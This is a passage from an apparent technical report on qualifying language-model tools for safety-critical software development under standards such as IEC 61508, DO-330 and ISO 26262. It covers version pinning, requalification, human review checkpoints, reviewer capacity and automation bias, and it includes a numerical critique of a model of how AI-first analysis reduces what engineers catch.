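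A company could therefore use the generator without measuring how often its tests are wrong, as long as it has analysed the possible failures and dealt with them. One safeguard is mutation testing, in which engineers deliberately put faults into the code. For example, they change the 5 to an 8, and if all the tests still pass, none of them checks the limit. Mutation testing does not show whether the expected results came from the code, so someone still has to compare the tests with the requirement.

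The classes are harder to apply to other AI tools. IEC 61508's examples of T1 include requirements tools that cannot generate code, which in 2010 were something close to databases. A language model that drafts requirements doesn't generate code either, but its drafts determine what programmers write. The example suggests T1, but the words "directly or indirectly" in the definition suggest T3. The definition is the better guide for an assessor. A coding agent that writes tests and then edits the code until they pass is clearly T3.

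In aviation, the need for qualification depends on whether anyone verifies the output. DO-178C requires a company to qualify a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required process if nobody verifies the output as the standard prescribes. A companion document, DO-330, defines five tool qualification levels (TQL), with TQL-1 the most demanding. The level depends on how critical the software is, from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to D, and on what the tool could do to it:

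| Software level | Output becomes part of the airborne software | Tool could miss an error, and the company also uses its output to reduce other work | Tool could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| **B** | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| **C** | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| **D** | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

If engineers review every test generated for an aircraft's brake controller, the generator needs no qualification. If they skip the review, it must be qualified at TQL-5. The company then writes down what it needs from the tool and tests it in the company's own environment to show that it meets those needs. The company does not have to know how the vendor built the tool. If the company also uses the generated tests to justify less code review, and the software is level A or B, the tool must be qualified at TQL-4, which requires evidence from the tool's development.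 A company that buys access to someone else's language model can hardly obtain that evidence.

TQL-5 looks feasible for AI because it treats the tool as a black box. The difficulty is in writing down what the company needs the tool to do. If the stated need is "The tool produces correct tests for every requirement", a single wrong test refutes it. A weaker statement, such as "95% of the tests are correct", can be true, but then the company has to explain what catches the other 5%.

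The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the same reasoning to AI. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested that an organisation may not have to qualify a tool if it fully and independently verifies the tool's output. An organisation that relies on unverified output in a safety-related activity should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Having a model confirm its own tests would hardly count as independent verification.

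The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software*, finalized in September 2025, recommends that medical device manufacturers define the software's intended use, assess the risk if it fails, choose assurance activities to match that risk, and keep a record. The risk is high if a failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. The FDA does not use tool classes for medical devices.

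Suppose the generator writes tests for the maximum dose rate of an infusion pump. If these tests are the last check on that limit, the risk is high, and the manufacturer should test the generator itself with written procedures and expected results. If an engineer reviews the tests and a later system test runs the whole pump at its maximum rate, a less formal trial of the generator may be enough. Applying the guidance this way takes some interpretation, since most of the FDA's examples come from manufacturing and record-keeping. The guidance is not binding, but US quality regulations do require manufacturers to validate the software they use in their quality systems.

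DO-330, IEC 61508 and the FDA all accept generated tests with little evidence about the tool if people verify the tests properly. ISO 26262 does the same through its tool confidence levels. If people don't verify the tests, DO-330 requires proof that the tool meets its stated needs, IEC 61508 requires an analysis of how the tool can fail and measures against those failures, and the FDA lets the manufacturer decide what evidence is needed based on its judgement of the risk.

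### Guidance written for AI

The ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), notes that mature functional safety standards did not cover AI at the time and that some prohibited it.

The usage levels in the report, such as B1 and B2 for development tools, are half of its scheme. The other half, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces in full, sorts the technology into three classes by how well existing methods can handle it:

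- **Class I:** developers can build and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** existing standards do not suffice, and no known methods close the gap.

One tool can contain components of different classes. The report classifies ordinary software libraries as class I and deep learning models as more likely class II or III. In NVIDIA's requirements reviewer, the database code would be class I and the language model class II or III.

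The report does not settle whether class II or class III applies to a language model, and the answer probably depends on how the model is used. People and programs can check a unit test in several ways, which favours class II for a model that writes unit tests. Class III seems more plausible for a model that generates hazard lists, because nobody can show that such a list is complete. The report also limits development tools to static learning, which ends before use, so a tool that keeps learning from engineers' corrections during a project falls outside its scheme.

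TR 5469 is advisory, according to Nemko Digital, part of a testing and certification company, which also describes it as groundwork for ISO/IEC TS 22440. This technical specification has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the British standards body's entry for the guidance part, describes a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024 and lists the examples part as a committee draft.

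Annex C of the requirements part, which covers AI-based software tools, is the most relevant to development. Siddique criticises the annex because, as he reads it, its approach is to class AI output as either correct or incorrect and then assess whether people can catch the errors. He was criticising a 2026 committee draft, which he cites under the wrong title, and his criticism may not apply to the final text.

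According to a draft on BSI's consultation site, the third edition of IEC 61508 applies to class I software algorithms, and to class II algorithms in combination with the additional requirements in TS 22440. If the final edition keeps this clause, companies will need TS 22440 to claim conformity for class II software. The clause does not cover class III. It seems aimed mainly at AI inside the product, so its effect on an AI test generator will depend on how assessors combine it with the rules for tools.

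The third edition also changes the rules around tools. According to the IEC, Part 1 makes the requirements on people's competence more detailed and adds requirements on levels of independence, while Part 2 adds a reference to off-line support tools. Gofore (2025), a consultancy, expects the tool qualification requirements to become more explicit.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, mostly concerns AI that carmakers install in road vehicles. Its clause on software tools covers the tools developers use to build AI models, such as training frameworks. A team that uses a language model to test conventional braking software still has to rely on the tool classification in ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018. Aviation has a similar gap. ED-324/ARP6983, which ELISA lists as planned for the end of 2026, deals with AI in aeronautical products. EASA's draft concept paper on AI, open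 for comment until August 2026, concentrates on AI that assists or replaces people in operations.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, second edition (2010) | Current | Binding through contracts, regulators or a claim of conformity |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Final draft; Part 3 registered in June, vote on Parts 1 and 2 due to close on 13 November | None yet |
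| ISO 26262, second edition (2018) | Current; third edition in preparation | Binding in the same ways as IEC 61508 |
| DO-178C and DO-330 (2011) | Current | Aviation regulators accept them as a means of compliance |
| FDA guidance on software assurance (2025) | Final | Advisory, on a binding duty to validate |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Current | Advisory |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, Parts 1 to 3 | Drafts | None yet |
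| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Current | Voluntary unless a contract requires it; covers AI in vehicles |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft after consultation | Advisory |

### Why a language model is hard to qualify

Tool qualification uses test results to predict how a tool will perform in later use. A compiler always handles the same input the same way and applies the same rules to similar inputs, so testing one version on selected programs gives good evidence about the programs it will compile later. A language model is less consistent in both respects, so its test results are weaker evidence.

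The model's output varies partly by design. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random from the more likely ones. Developers can set the software to always pick the most probable piece, but small differences in the probabilities remain because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of its additions. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A hosted service processes many customers' requests together, and the order of its additions can depend on how many arrive at once. When two pieces are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change which one is picked and all the text after it.

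Di Miscio and Saracino see a conflict between this lack of reproducibility and the expectations in ISO 26262 for safety-critical activities. They address part of the problem with standard formats and versioned retrieval from the knowledge base, so that the model receives the same requirement each time. A company that runs a model on its own computers can remove most of the remaining variation with suitable software.

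But the company needs to know how the tool treats requirements that were not in the test, and repeatability is not evidence of that. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input might still flag the braking limit of 8 in one sentence and miss it when an engineer replaces "shall not exceed" with "must stay below".

Engineers do accept statistical evidence elsewhere. The ELISA Project reports that Jan Altenberg argued at the London workshop that modern processors are too complex for static analysis alone to establish their timing. His organisation, OSADL, therefore runs test boards continuously and collects their data every five minutes. A company could likewise run an AI generator on a long series of tasks with known answers. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because engineers can compare a measured delay with a limit, but a generated test can be wrong in a way that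 nobody thought to include in the series.

### Pinning, logging and requalification

A company can measure variation between runs before it adopts a tool, but a later change to the model can make those measurements obsolete. Providers of hosted models commonly offer a general name that always refers to their newest model, along with dated versions that stay fixed until the provider retires them. Version pinning means using a dated version. The team also has to pin the prompts, settings, knowledge base and surrounding software, since each can change the output. IEC 61508-3 requires configuration management to ensure that projects use only qualified versions of T2 and T3 tools, which rules out using the general name because the provider can switch it to a different model at any time.

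A pinned version lasts only as long as the provider keeps it running, while a car can be on the road for 15 years or more. In London, Urribarri described a related problem, according to the ELISA Project. Code repositories such as Google Code had shut down, and companies could no longer verify what had compiled a safety-qualified program years earlier. The problem is worse with a hosted model because the customer never had a copy. A company can avoid it by choosing a model whose parameters it can download and archive. Kirchner and Knoll used a model that ran on a company's own computers, but it was small and needed many attempts, so a company may have to accept a less capable model to have one it can keep.

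A log helps to limit the damage from a bad test, although it cannot stop the test from entering the project. For each task, it should record the model version, the prompt, the exact version of the requirement, the settings, the output and the engineer's decision. If a team discovers in October that the model it used from March to June tended to ignore exemptions, it can use the log to list every requirement the model handled in those months and review them again. Otherwise, the team has to recheck the whole project or hope that later tests caught the errors.

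When the model changes, IEC 61508-3 requires the company to qualify the new version. The company may reuse earlier evidence if it can show that the functional differences do not disturb the other tools and that the new version is unlikely to contain significant new, unknown faults. A compiler vendor can support this with a list of changes. A model provider can publish better benchmark scores, but nobody can list the differences because any part of the model's behaviour may have shifted. Tetteh and colleagues' safety analyses differed greatly between models, which gives an idea of how large the shift could be.

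The practical substitute is to run the new model on the same tasks as the old one and compare the results case by case, because a better total can hide new misses. Suppose an old AI reviewer finds 180 of 200 known defects and its successor finds 184. The successor may have found 14 defects that the old one missed but overlooked 10 that the old one found. If those 10 all involve missing exemptions, the new model is worse for the braking requirement despite its higher score. The team then has to add a check for exemptions or keep the old model.

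Full requalification every few months would use up much of the time that AI saves. A company could instead keep one version for a whole project and requalify between projects, though it would then be working with an older model. It could also run a short set of known cases every day to detect large changes that the provider did not announce. A small set will miss subtle changes, so it cannot replace requalification.

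### The dispute over certification credit

A company gets certification credit for an AI tool when an assessor accepts the tool's output as evidence that the company has done a required activity. The company can then do less of that activity by other means. Charrier, who works for the operating-system vendor Wind River, would claim no credit for AI tools until the qualification standard changes. In his slides for ELISA, he cites the unpredictability of AI and uncertainty about how developers trained it and whether anyone can explain its decisions.

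These two further concerns matter less for some tools. TQL-5 does not require a company to know how a vendor developed its tool, and an engineer can judge a unit test without knowing why the model wrote it. Predictability is harder to dismiss, because credit matters precisely when nobody checks the individual output.

Di Miscio and Saracino go slightly further than Charrier, since they accept the findings of NVIDIA's AI reviewer as supporting evidence. In the safety argument, the company would claim that it validated its requirements through "human review augmented by DCCC-SRS automated analysis". An assessor could remove the AI's results from the argument and see whether the rest still meets every requirement. If it does, NVIDIA's position is compatible with Charrier's. If the engineers reviewed fewer requirements because the tool had already checked them, the company has in effect claimed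 credit for the tool's work.

The dispute also concerns only cases where an AI reviewer reports nothing or all the generated tests pass, because a company claiming credit for those results would be treating the absence of a finding as evidence of safety. When the reviewer reports a contradiction with the hazard analysis or a generated test fails, an engineer can check the result, and it's useful whether or not anyone has qualified the tool. A company can therefore get much of the benefit of AI without claiming any credit for it.

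Siddique thinks companies should qualify the whole workflow, meaning the tool, the people who use it and the order in which they work, rather than the tool alone. He argues that a plausible but incomplete hazard list does not count as a malfunction under current definitions, yet it can keep engineers from looking for the missing hazards. Two failure analyses can look identical even if engineers reasoned through one and accepted the AI's suggestions in the other. He therefore wants assessors to ask how people and AI divided each task and which findings came from the AI.

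Existing rules are closer to this than Siddique suggests. ISO 26262's tool classification already accounts for the surrounding process, and DO-178C accounts for whether someone verifies the output. Neither distinguishes an engineer who analysed the system before seeing the AI's answer from one who started with that answer. EASA warns more generally that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

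Workflow qualification does not yet give assessors a threshold to apply, because Siddique's model is theoretical and uses illustrative values that no safety team has measured. For now, Charrier's rule is safer for any evidence a standard requires. Companies can still begin to record what Siddique's assessors would need, such as time stamps for the engineers' own analysis and for the AI's report.

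## Mandatory human checkpoints and their limits

Under Charrier's rule, a person decides on every required piece of safety evidence. Di Miscio's human checkpoints make that decision a fixed step in the process. Most safety projects already have sign-offs that look similar, but an assessor can't tell from a signature whether the signer could have noticed a wrong braking limit or done anything about it.

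### What makes a checkpoint more than a signature

The person at the checkpoint needs the authority to reject the work. If an engineer finds a braking limit of 8 metres per second squared where the hazard analysis called for 5, the requirement has to go back to its author, even if the release is due that evening. If a project manager can overrule the engineer without a safety argument, the checkpoint is only advisory. Woven by Toyota's *agentic ai for a zero accident future* describes a tool, MISRA Copilot, that keeps this authority with people. It proposes annotated fixes for breaches of the MISRA coding rules, which experienced engineers accept or reject, and never changes code automatically.

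Reviewers' competence matters more than the formality of the review. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) cites earlier research on software inspections, which found that a more formal process took longer without finding more defects and that reviewers' expertise made the most difference. A second signature from someone who knows little about braking therefore adds little. Siddique divides competence in safety engineering into knowledge of the technical domain, knowledge of the standards, operational experience, understanding of the context, and judgement, and argues that no single professional is strongest in all five. A hazard rating may therefore need two people at the checkpoint, such as a functional safety engineer and someone who has investigated rear-end collisions.

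The reviewer should also be someone other than the author, and AI makes it less obvious who the author is. An engineer who prompts a generator, edits the draft and submits it may not have written any of it, but she chose what to ask for and has already found the answer acceptable. A colleague has to do the review, because a company that counts her as the "human in the loop" is having her check her own work.

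Reviewers need enough time, and they should record a reason for each decision. An engineer with three minutes per requirement has time to read it but not to check it against the hazard analysis. A note such as "limit of 5 matches the safety goal, emergency exemption present" commits the engineer to having compared the requirement with the hazard analysis, which "OK" does not. The engineer has to write the note personally, since a language model would produce a convincing one for any requirement. If the records show that a checkpoint has passed 2,000 requirements and rejected none, someone should find out whether the requirements were all sound or the reviewers stopped reading them carefully.

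### Checkpoints along one requirement

A team cannot stop for a human decision after every AI output, so it has to choose. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, sort the uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by how autonomously the model works, how much impact it has and how observable its output is. The last property is especially useful for placing checkpoints, because a human decision is worth most where later activities would not reveal the error. For the braking requirement, this suggests four places:

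| Checkpoint | What the engineer compares | What happens if an error passes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rating | The ratings for severity, exposure and controllability with the driving situation | The team builds to the wrong integrity level, and all later work conforms to it |
| Software requirement | The limit and the emergency exemption with the safety goal | The code and the tests both adopt the 8 |
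| Test specification | The expected results with the requirement, without looking at the code | The tests confirm whatever the code does |
| Release | The braking measured in the car with the safety goal | The car reaches its buyers with the error |

The table omits code review because programs can do more of the checking at that stage. The standards may still require a person to review the code, but once the requirement and the expected test results are right, an ordinary unit test will catch a cap of 8.

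Each approval should apply to one exact version of the text. Suppose an engineer approves a requirement and an AI tool then rewords it to remove an ambiguity. The approval should lapse, and a code generator should not be able to start from the new wording. Ordinary software can enforce this by storing the approval with a checksum, a short value computed from the text that changes when the text does.

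### Reviewers before generators

The order in which a company introduces AI tools determines what people at these checkpoints have to judge. Di Miscio and Saracino recommend introducing AI that reviews human work before AI that generates work. They argue that this limits the risk to overconfidence, whereas a generator can put errors directly into the work product. They add that a well-established review process can later serve as a safety net for the generators, with people having authority over both.

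The slides make generation conditional on review becoming "boringly reliable", but they give no numerical threshold and don't specify what the reviewer must be reliable at. Engineers and language models make different mistakes. A tired engineer may type 8 instead of 5, while a generator is more likely to write a fluent requirement that omits the exemption for emergencies. Two years of good results on human drafts are therefore little evidence that a reviewer can check generated ones, and the company would have to test it again on a generator's typical errors before using the generator.

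*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) sets out a more ambitious plan, in which AI designs the software architecture, writes the code and test cases, and carries out reviews. Every AI tool in the chain is classified, and conventional methods such as static analysis and code coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests run, then validate the results. Slotosch, who has led Germany's delegation on AI tool qualification, expects that "only a minimal number of human interventions" will remain, but he calls the concept primarily theoretical and says it lacks practical experience.

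Both plans surround AI with deterministic checks and differ mainly in how much they leave to people. Code and tests that share the wrong braking limit of 8 can pass both static analysis and coverage checks. Slotosch's approach is therefore more convincing for the steps that follow a correct requirement and correct expected results than for the steps that produce them. His toolchain covers software development under Part 6 of ISO 26262, which comes after the hazard analysis in Part 3. If his few human interventions covered the software requirement and the test specification, his plan would be closer to Di Miscio's than it first appears.

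*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes a rule that StrongDM, a software company outside the safety field, gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." A company under ISO 26262 could not adopt that rule openly, but it could gradually move towards the same practice if AI wrote more code than its engineers could read.

### Review capacity

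*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed measurements of this drift. The study is of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software and whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it enters the main version. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

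The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human-written comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

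Percentages understate the change because the total grew at the same time. For every 100 pull requests at the start, the company had 310 at the end, and the published shares translate roughly as follows (assuming that the shares and the growth start from the same period):

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
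| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

The reviewers together wrote more commented reviews than before, and the median reviewer still wrote about three a month. But the volume of work grew faster, and most of the additional work received only a silent approval or no human review. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but the record doesn't show whether it did.

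He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These findings could fairly be cited in favor of less human review, but He and colleagues caution that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems. This gap is serious for safety because a cruise control that brakes too gently in an emergency would show nothing unusual in its first two weeks.

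The company was not in a regulated industry and could let work bypass its reviewers. Late in the period, it began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. A carmaker with mandatory checkpoints would more likely see a growing queue or faster approvals. Comparable figures from carmakers or aircraft manufacturers are hard to find. Outside this one company, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI code repositories from 224 organisations. People typically reviewed pull requests with traceable AI use less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. When they did review, they wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time on both kinds of pull request.

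A common rule of thumb for careful code inspection, at most 200 lines an hour, gives a rough estimate of what a safety team could handle. An engineer who inspects for two hours a day, which is a lot alongside other work, gets through 400 lines, and four such engineers get through 1,600. If a code generator delivers 4,000 lines a day, the backlog grows by 2,400 lines daily. After 20 working days it holds 48,000 lines, or 30 days of work for all four engineers. They could keep up and still approve every line by reading 500 lines an hour, but they would have about 7 seconds per line instead of 18.

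An AI reviewer on its own creates less of this pressure, which supports Di Miscio and Saracino's order of adoption. At a company studied in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), the number of human comments per pull request did not fall significantly after an AI reviewer was introduced. Pull requests also took longer to close, possibly because developers were fixing what the tool had found. The company got extra checking but no clear time saving. The shortage of reviewers becomes severe when AI also writes the work.

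### How people review with AI findings in front of them

Giving reviewers enough time would not help if the AI's findings changed what they look for. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI security auditors, summarises research on automation bias that separates two resulting errors. People commit an error of omission when they miss a problem the tool did not flag, for example by approving the limit of 8 because the AI's report was clean. They commit an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, for example by deleting the emergency exemption because the AI wrongly flagged it as a contradiction.

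The experiment closest to engineering review is in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024). In three settings, 29 professional developers reviewed code without help, starting from a review by ChatGPT Plus with GPT-4, or starting from a review that the researchers had written to cover all the major issues and ChatGPT had reworded. The last setting imitates an AI reviewer that misses no major issues.

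On average, the developers adopted 89% of the issues the AI raised. Many of these issues were valid, so the high rate alone doesn't show bias. More worryingly, the developers concentrated on the places the AI had highlighted and potentially overlooked others. They saved no time because they had to verify the AI's comments, and they felt no more confident. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports, apparently from the same experiment, that the AI reviews led developers to find more minor issues but not more severe ones.

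For a safety team, this is disappointing but not alarming. The developers' attention shifted, but the reported results do not include a drop in the severe issues they found. With 29 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect in either direction. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a better one would presumably flag more of the severe issues, though developers might not look any harder at the places it left unflagged.

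Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods found a much larger effect in health care. In the study they describe in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed 10 historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI-predicted probability of an emergency, with AI annotations on the patient's data, or with both. Good performance meant rating concern high for emergencies and low for the other cases.

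Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants separated emergencies from other patients without AI. For example, if their average concern ratings without AI were 8 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a 100% drop would remove the 4-point gap, and a larger drop would mean more concern for the stable patients than for the emergencies. The misleading predictions caused these drops even on cases that participants handled easily alone. Annotations did not significantly change the effect of the predictions.

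According to Morey, Rayo and Woods, the participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, even though they had neither stopped trying nor knowingly handed the decision to the AI. The researchers add that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. If this holds for engineers, a company can't solve the problem by choosing senior reviewers or reminding everyone to pay attention.

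It may hold only in part. Nearly all the participants were students, the figures describe the extremes of AI performance, and an engineer reviewing a requirement can usually consult the hazard analysis. The researchers also have a stake in the conclusion because they developed and promote the testing method they used. But the pattern isn't confined to nursing. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

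*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations from the AI can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An AI reviewer that prints the safety goal beside the requirement makes the 8 easy to check. A paragraph explaining why a hazard deserves a low severity rating is harder to check, because the engineer has to redo most of the analysis.

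Fraunhofer IESE's *Unlocking Automotive Safety* presents a tool of the latter kind, LASAR, which proposes severity, exposure and controllability ratings, with reasons and examples, for engineers to review, modify or approve. Fraunhofer IESE reports that the reasoning increased engineers' confidence in the quality of the analysis. But that confidence is a poor guide to quality, because in Wu and colleagues' tests, which used other tools, the models wrongly classified more hazards as needing no special safety measures when they wrote out their reasoning first.

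### The Competence Shadow model

Siddique has tried to calculate how much the order of work matters. His term "competence shadow" refers to the hazards that engineers fail to consider because an AI's analysis has already shaped their thinking. His model assumes that an engineer alone would find 85% of the safety issues and an AI alone would find 65%, then estimates what share they would find together if the AI goes first, if they work independently, and if the engineer goes first.

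If the AI goes first, the engineer keeps the 65% it found and can add some of the remaining 35%. Siddique multiplies the engineer's normal ability to find an issue by four factors:

- **0.8 for framing**, because the AI's way of dividing up the problem hides some kinds of issue.
- **0.3 for attention**, because 70% of the effort goes into verifying what the AI found.
- **0.7 for self-doubt**, because engineers drop some correct findings that the AI did not make.
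- **0.6 for time**, because managers shorten the schedule when they see how fast the AI is.

The product of the four factors is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.1008, so the engineer retains about a tenth of the usual ability to find what the AI missed. The combined detection rate is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.1008 × 0.85 = 0.68, or 68%, which is 17 percentage points below the engineer working alone. Without the four factors, the rate would be 95%, and attention accounts for most of the difference.

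If everyone works independently, nobody sees the AI's list until a lead analyst combines the results at the end. Siddique assumes that the people and the AI have correlated weaknesses on 30% of the issues and all miss 40% of those, so they all miss 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the total. They miss an issue in the other 70% only if every person and the AI overlook it independently. With three engineers, the share of issues found is 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 = 0.88.

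If the engineer goes first, the AI can only add to the 85%. Siddique assumes that the AI loses 30% of its ability because seeing the engineer's list biases it, and that the engineer accepts 70% of its new findings. The result is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90.

| Arrangement | Published result | Engineers assumed | Same formula with one engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer without AI | 85% | 1 | 85% |
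| AI first | 68% | 1 | 68% |
| Independent work | 88% | 3 | 84% |
| Engineer first | 90% | 1 | 90% |

The published comparison is uneven because independent work uses three engineers and the others use one. With three engineers, AI-first work would rise from 68% to 73%. With one, independent work gives 84%, which is lower than the engineer's 85% without any AI. That can't be right, since adding another list to the engineer's cannot remove anything from it. The error arises because the assumptions are inconsistent. If the AI contributes nothing, the formula for independent work gives a single engineer 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15 = 77.5% instead of 85%. Measured against 77.5%, the AI adds about 7 points for one engineer. For three engineers it adds less than 0.2 points, so the engineers account for almost all of the 88%.

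Siddique also miscalculates how good the AI has to be before AI-first work matches the engineer alone. His paper gives a threshold of 0.74 in both the first version and the second, dated 27 March 2026, but his own formula gives 0.85 × (1 − 0.1008) / (1 − 0.1008 × 0.85) ≈ 0.84. An AI that finds 74% of the issues would bring the total to only 76%. The correction strengthens his argument, because the AI has to be almost as good as the engineer.

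The larger problem is that the four factors are assumptions, and Siddique calls measuring them the essential next step. For AI-first work to break even with an AI that finds 65%, the engineer would have to retain about 67% of the normal ability to find what the AI missed, whereas Siddique assumes 10%. The experiment with 29 developers supports the idea that attention shifts, but it does not establish where real reviewers fall between 10% and 67%, or whether they exceed 67%.

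The model is also inconsistent about time. Siddique writes that time pressure affects the engineer's initial analysis when the engineer goes first, but the formula behind the 90% leaves it out. If managers cut that time by the same 40% as in the AI-first case, the engineer finds 51% alone. The AI's contribution is still 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.3185, so the total is 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.3185 = 67%, and the advantage of going first disappears. The order of work and the time allowed for it therefore have to be decided together.

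### Keeping the human decision independent

Review software can withhold the AI's report until the engineer has submitted a verdict. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance in experiments with people. The software then shows where the two verdicts differ. Because self-doubt can lead engineers to drop correct findings, the software should require a written reason for withdrawing a finding as well as for accepting one from the AI. The company also gets a list of defects that its engineers found and its AI missed, which it would never see if the AI went first.

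Engineers may not welcome having to review a change before they see the AI's summary. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, where developers tried one tool that started with an AI review and another that answered questions on demand. They generally preferred the AI-led version, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The experiment recorded their preferences but did not measure how many defects they missed. A team that finds the AI's summary convenient will be tempted to open it early, so the software has to enforce the order.

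Going first also requires the engineer to do a full analysis, which makes this arrangement hard to apply to AI generators. An engineer who writes the braking requirement before reading the generated one doesn't need the generator. A less laborious version is for the engineer to list, from the safety goal alone, what the requirement must contain: a limit of 5, an exemption for emergencies, and the conditions for that exemption. The engineer then compares the generated text with this list. The comparison will catch a missing exemption, but not an issue that the engineer also failed to think of. Siddique recommends choosing the arrangement separately for each activity, and a company could reserve the full human-first analysis for hazard ratings and the most critical requirements.

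Protected review time means scheduling a minimum number of review hours that managers cannot cut because the AI worked quickly. There is little evidence that this improves engineering reviews. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) bases its advice about time pressure on Rosbach and colleagues' (2024) study of pathologists, and notes that pathology isn't software review. The case for protecting time rests more on arithmetic. The team that can review 1,600 lines a day can stop its generator whenever the queue exceeds, say, two days of work. The generator then averages 1,600 lines a day instead of 4,000, and the company loses output it could not have checked anyway. He and colleagues similarly advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review, and to decide in advance which changes can skip human review.

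A company can test whether reviewers actually catch errors, which neither measure shows, by planting defects. Someone outside the review team inserts known errors into some of the work, and the company counts how many the reviewers find. Airport security tests screeners the same way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. To test for automation bias, the company would also delete any finding about the planted defect from the AI's report, so that reviewers see a clean result where there is an error.

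Suppose a company plants 40 such defects. One group of engineers reviews the work without an AI report and finds 34 of them, or 85%. A comparable group sees the clean reports first and finds 17. The second group has kept half of its normal ability to find defects. That is far more than the tenth that Siddique assumes, but less than the 67% needed to break even with an AI that finds 65% of the issues. The company's own data would then give it a reason to have engineers review the work before seeing the AI report. Morey, Rayo and Woods recommend a broader version of this test, in which people work with the AI on cases it handles well, cases it handles poorly and cases where it fails.

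Planted defects have practical drawbacks. A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many defects reviewers catch. If they find 15 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Typing errors are also easier to spot than missing exemptions, so a company that plants only wrong numbers will overestimate its reviewers. Real defects from earlier projects are better to plant. Reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully than usual, which helps if the planting continues indefinitely but makes the results misleading if it lasts only a month. The company also has to keep planted defects out of the product. The safest way is to plant them only in copies that can never enter the product, and to have the release software reject any file that contains one.

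## The argument for accepting false alarms to avoid missed defects

Engineers at human checkpoints have limited time, and every report from an AI reviewer takes some of it. Di Miscio and Saracino nevertheless want companies to tune reviewers for high recall and put up with more false alarms. Their slides support this with the claim that one more review is cheap, but the complete argument needs four premises:

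1. A missed defect costs far more than a false alarm.
2. Tuning can turn misses into reports.
3. Engineers will still examine the reports properly when there are many more of them.
4. A company cannot rely on later layers to catch what the reviewer misses.

If tuning produces only more false alarms, the company gains nothing. If engineers start dismissing reports unread, they dismiss the correct ones too. If later layers catch nearly everything, a miss costs the company little. All three conditions depend on the tool, the team and the rest of the process, so a company has to measure them. (NVIDIA's position on later layers isn't entirely consistent, since the TD1 rating it expects requires high confidence that its process catches the reviewer's misses.) The premise that a missed defect costs more than a false alarm also depends on facts, but a company can calculate how large the difference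 has to be and roughly estimate from project records how large it is.

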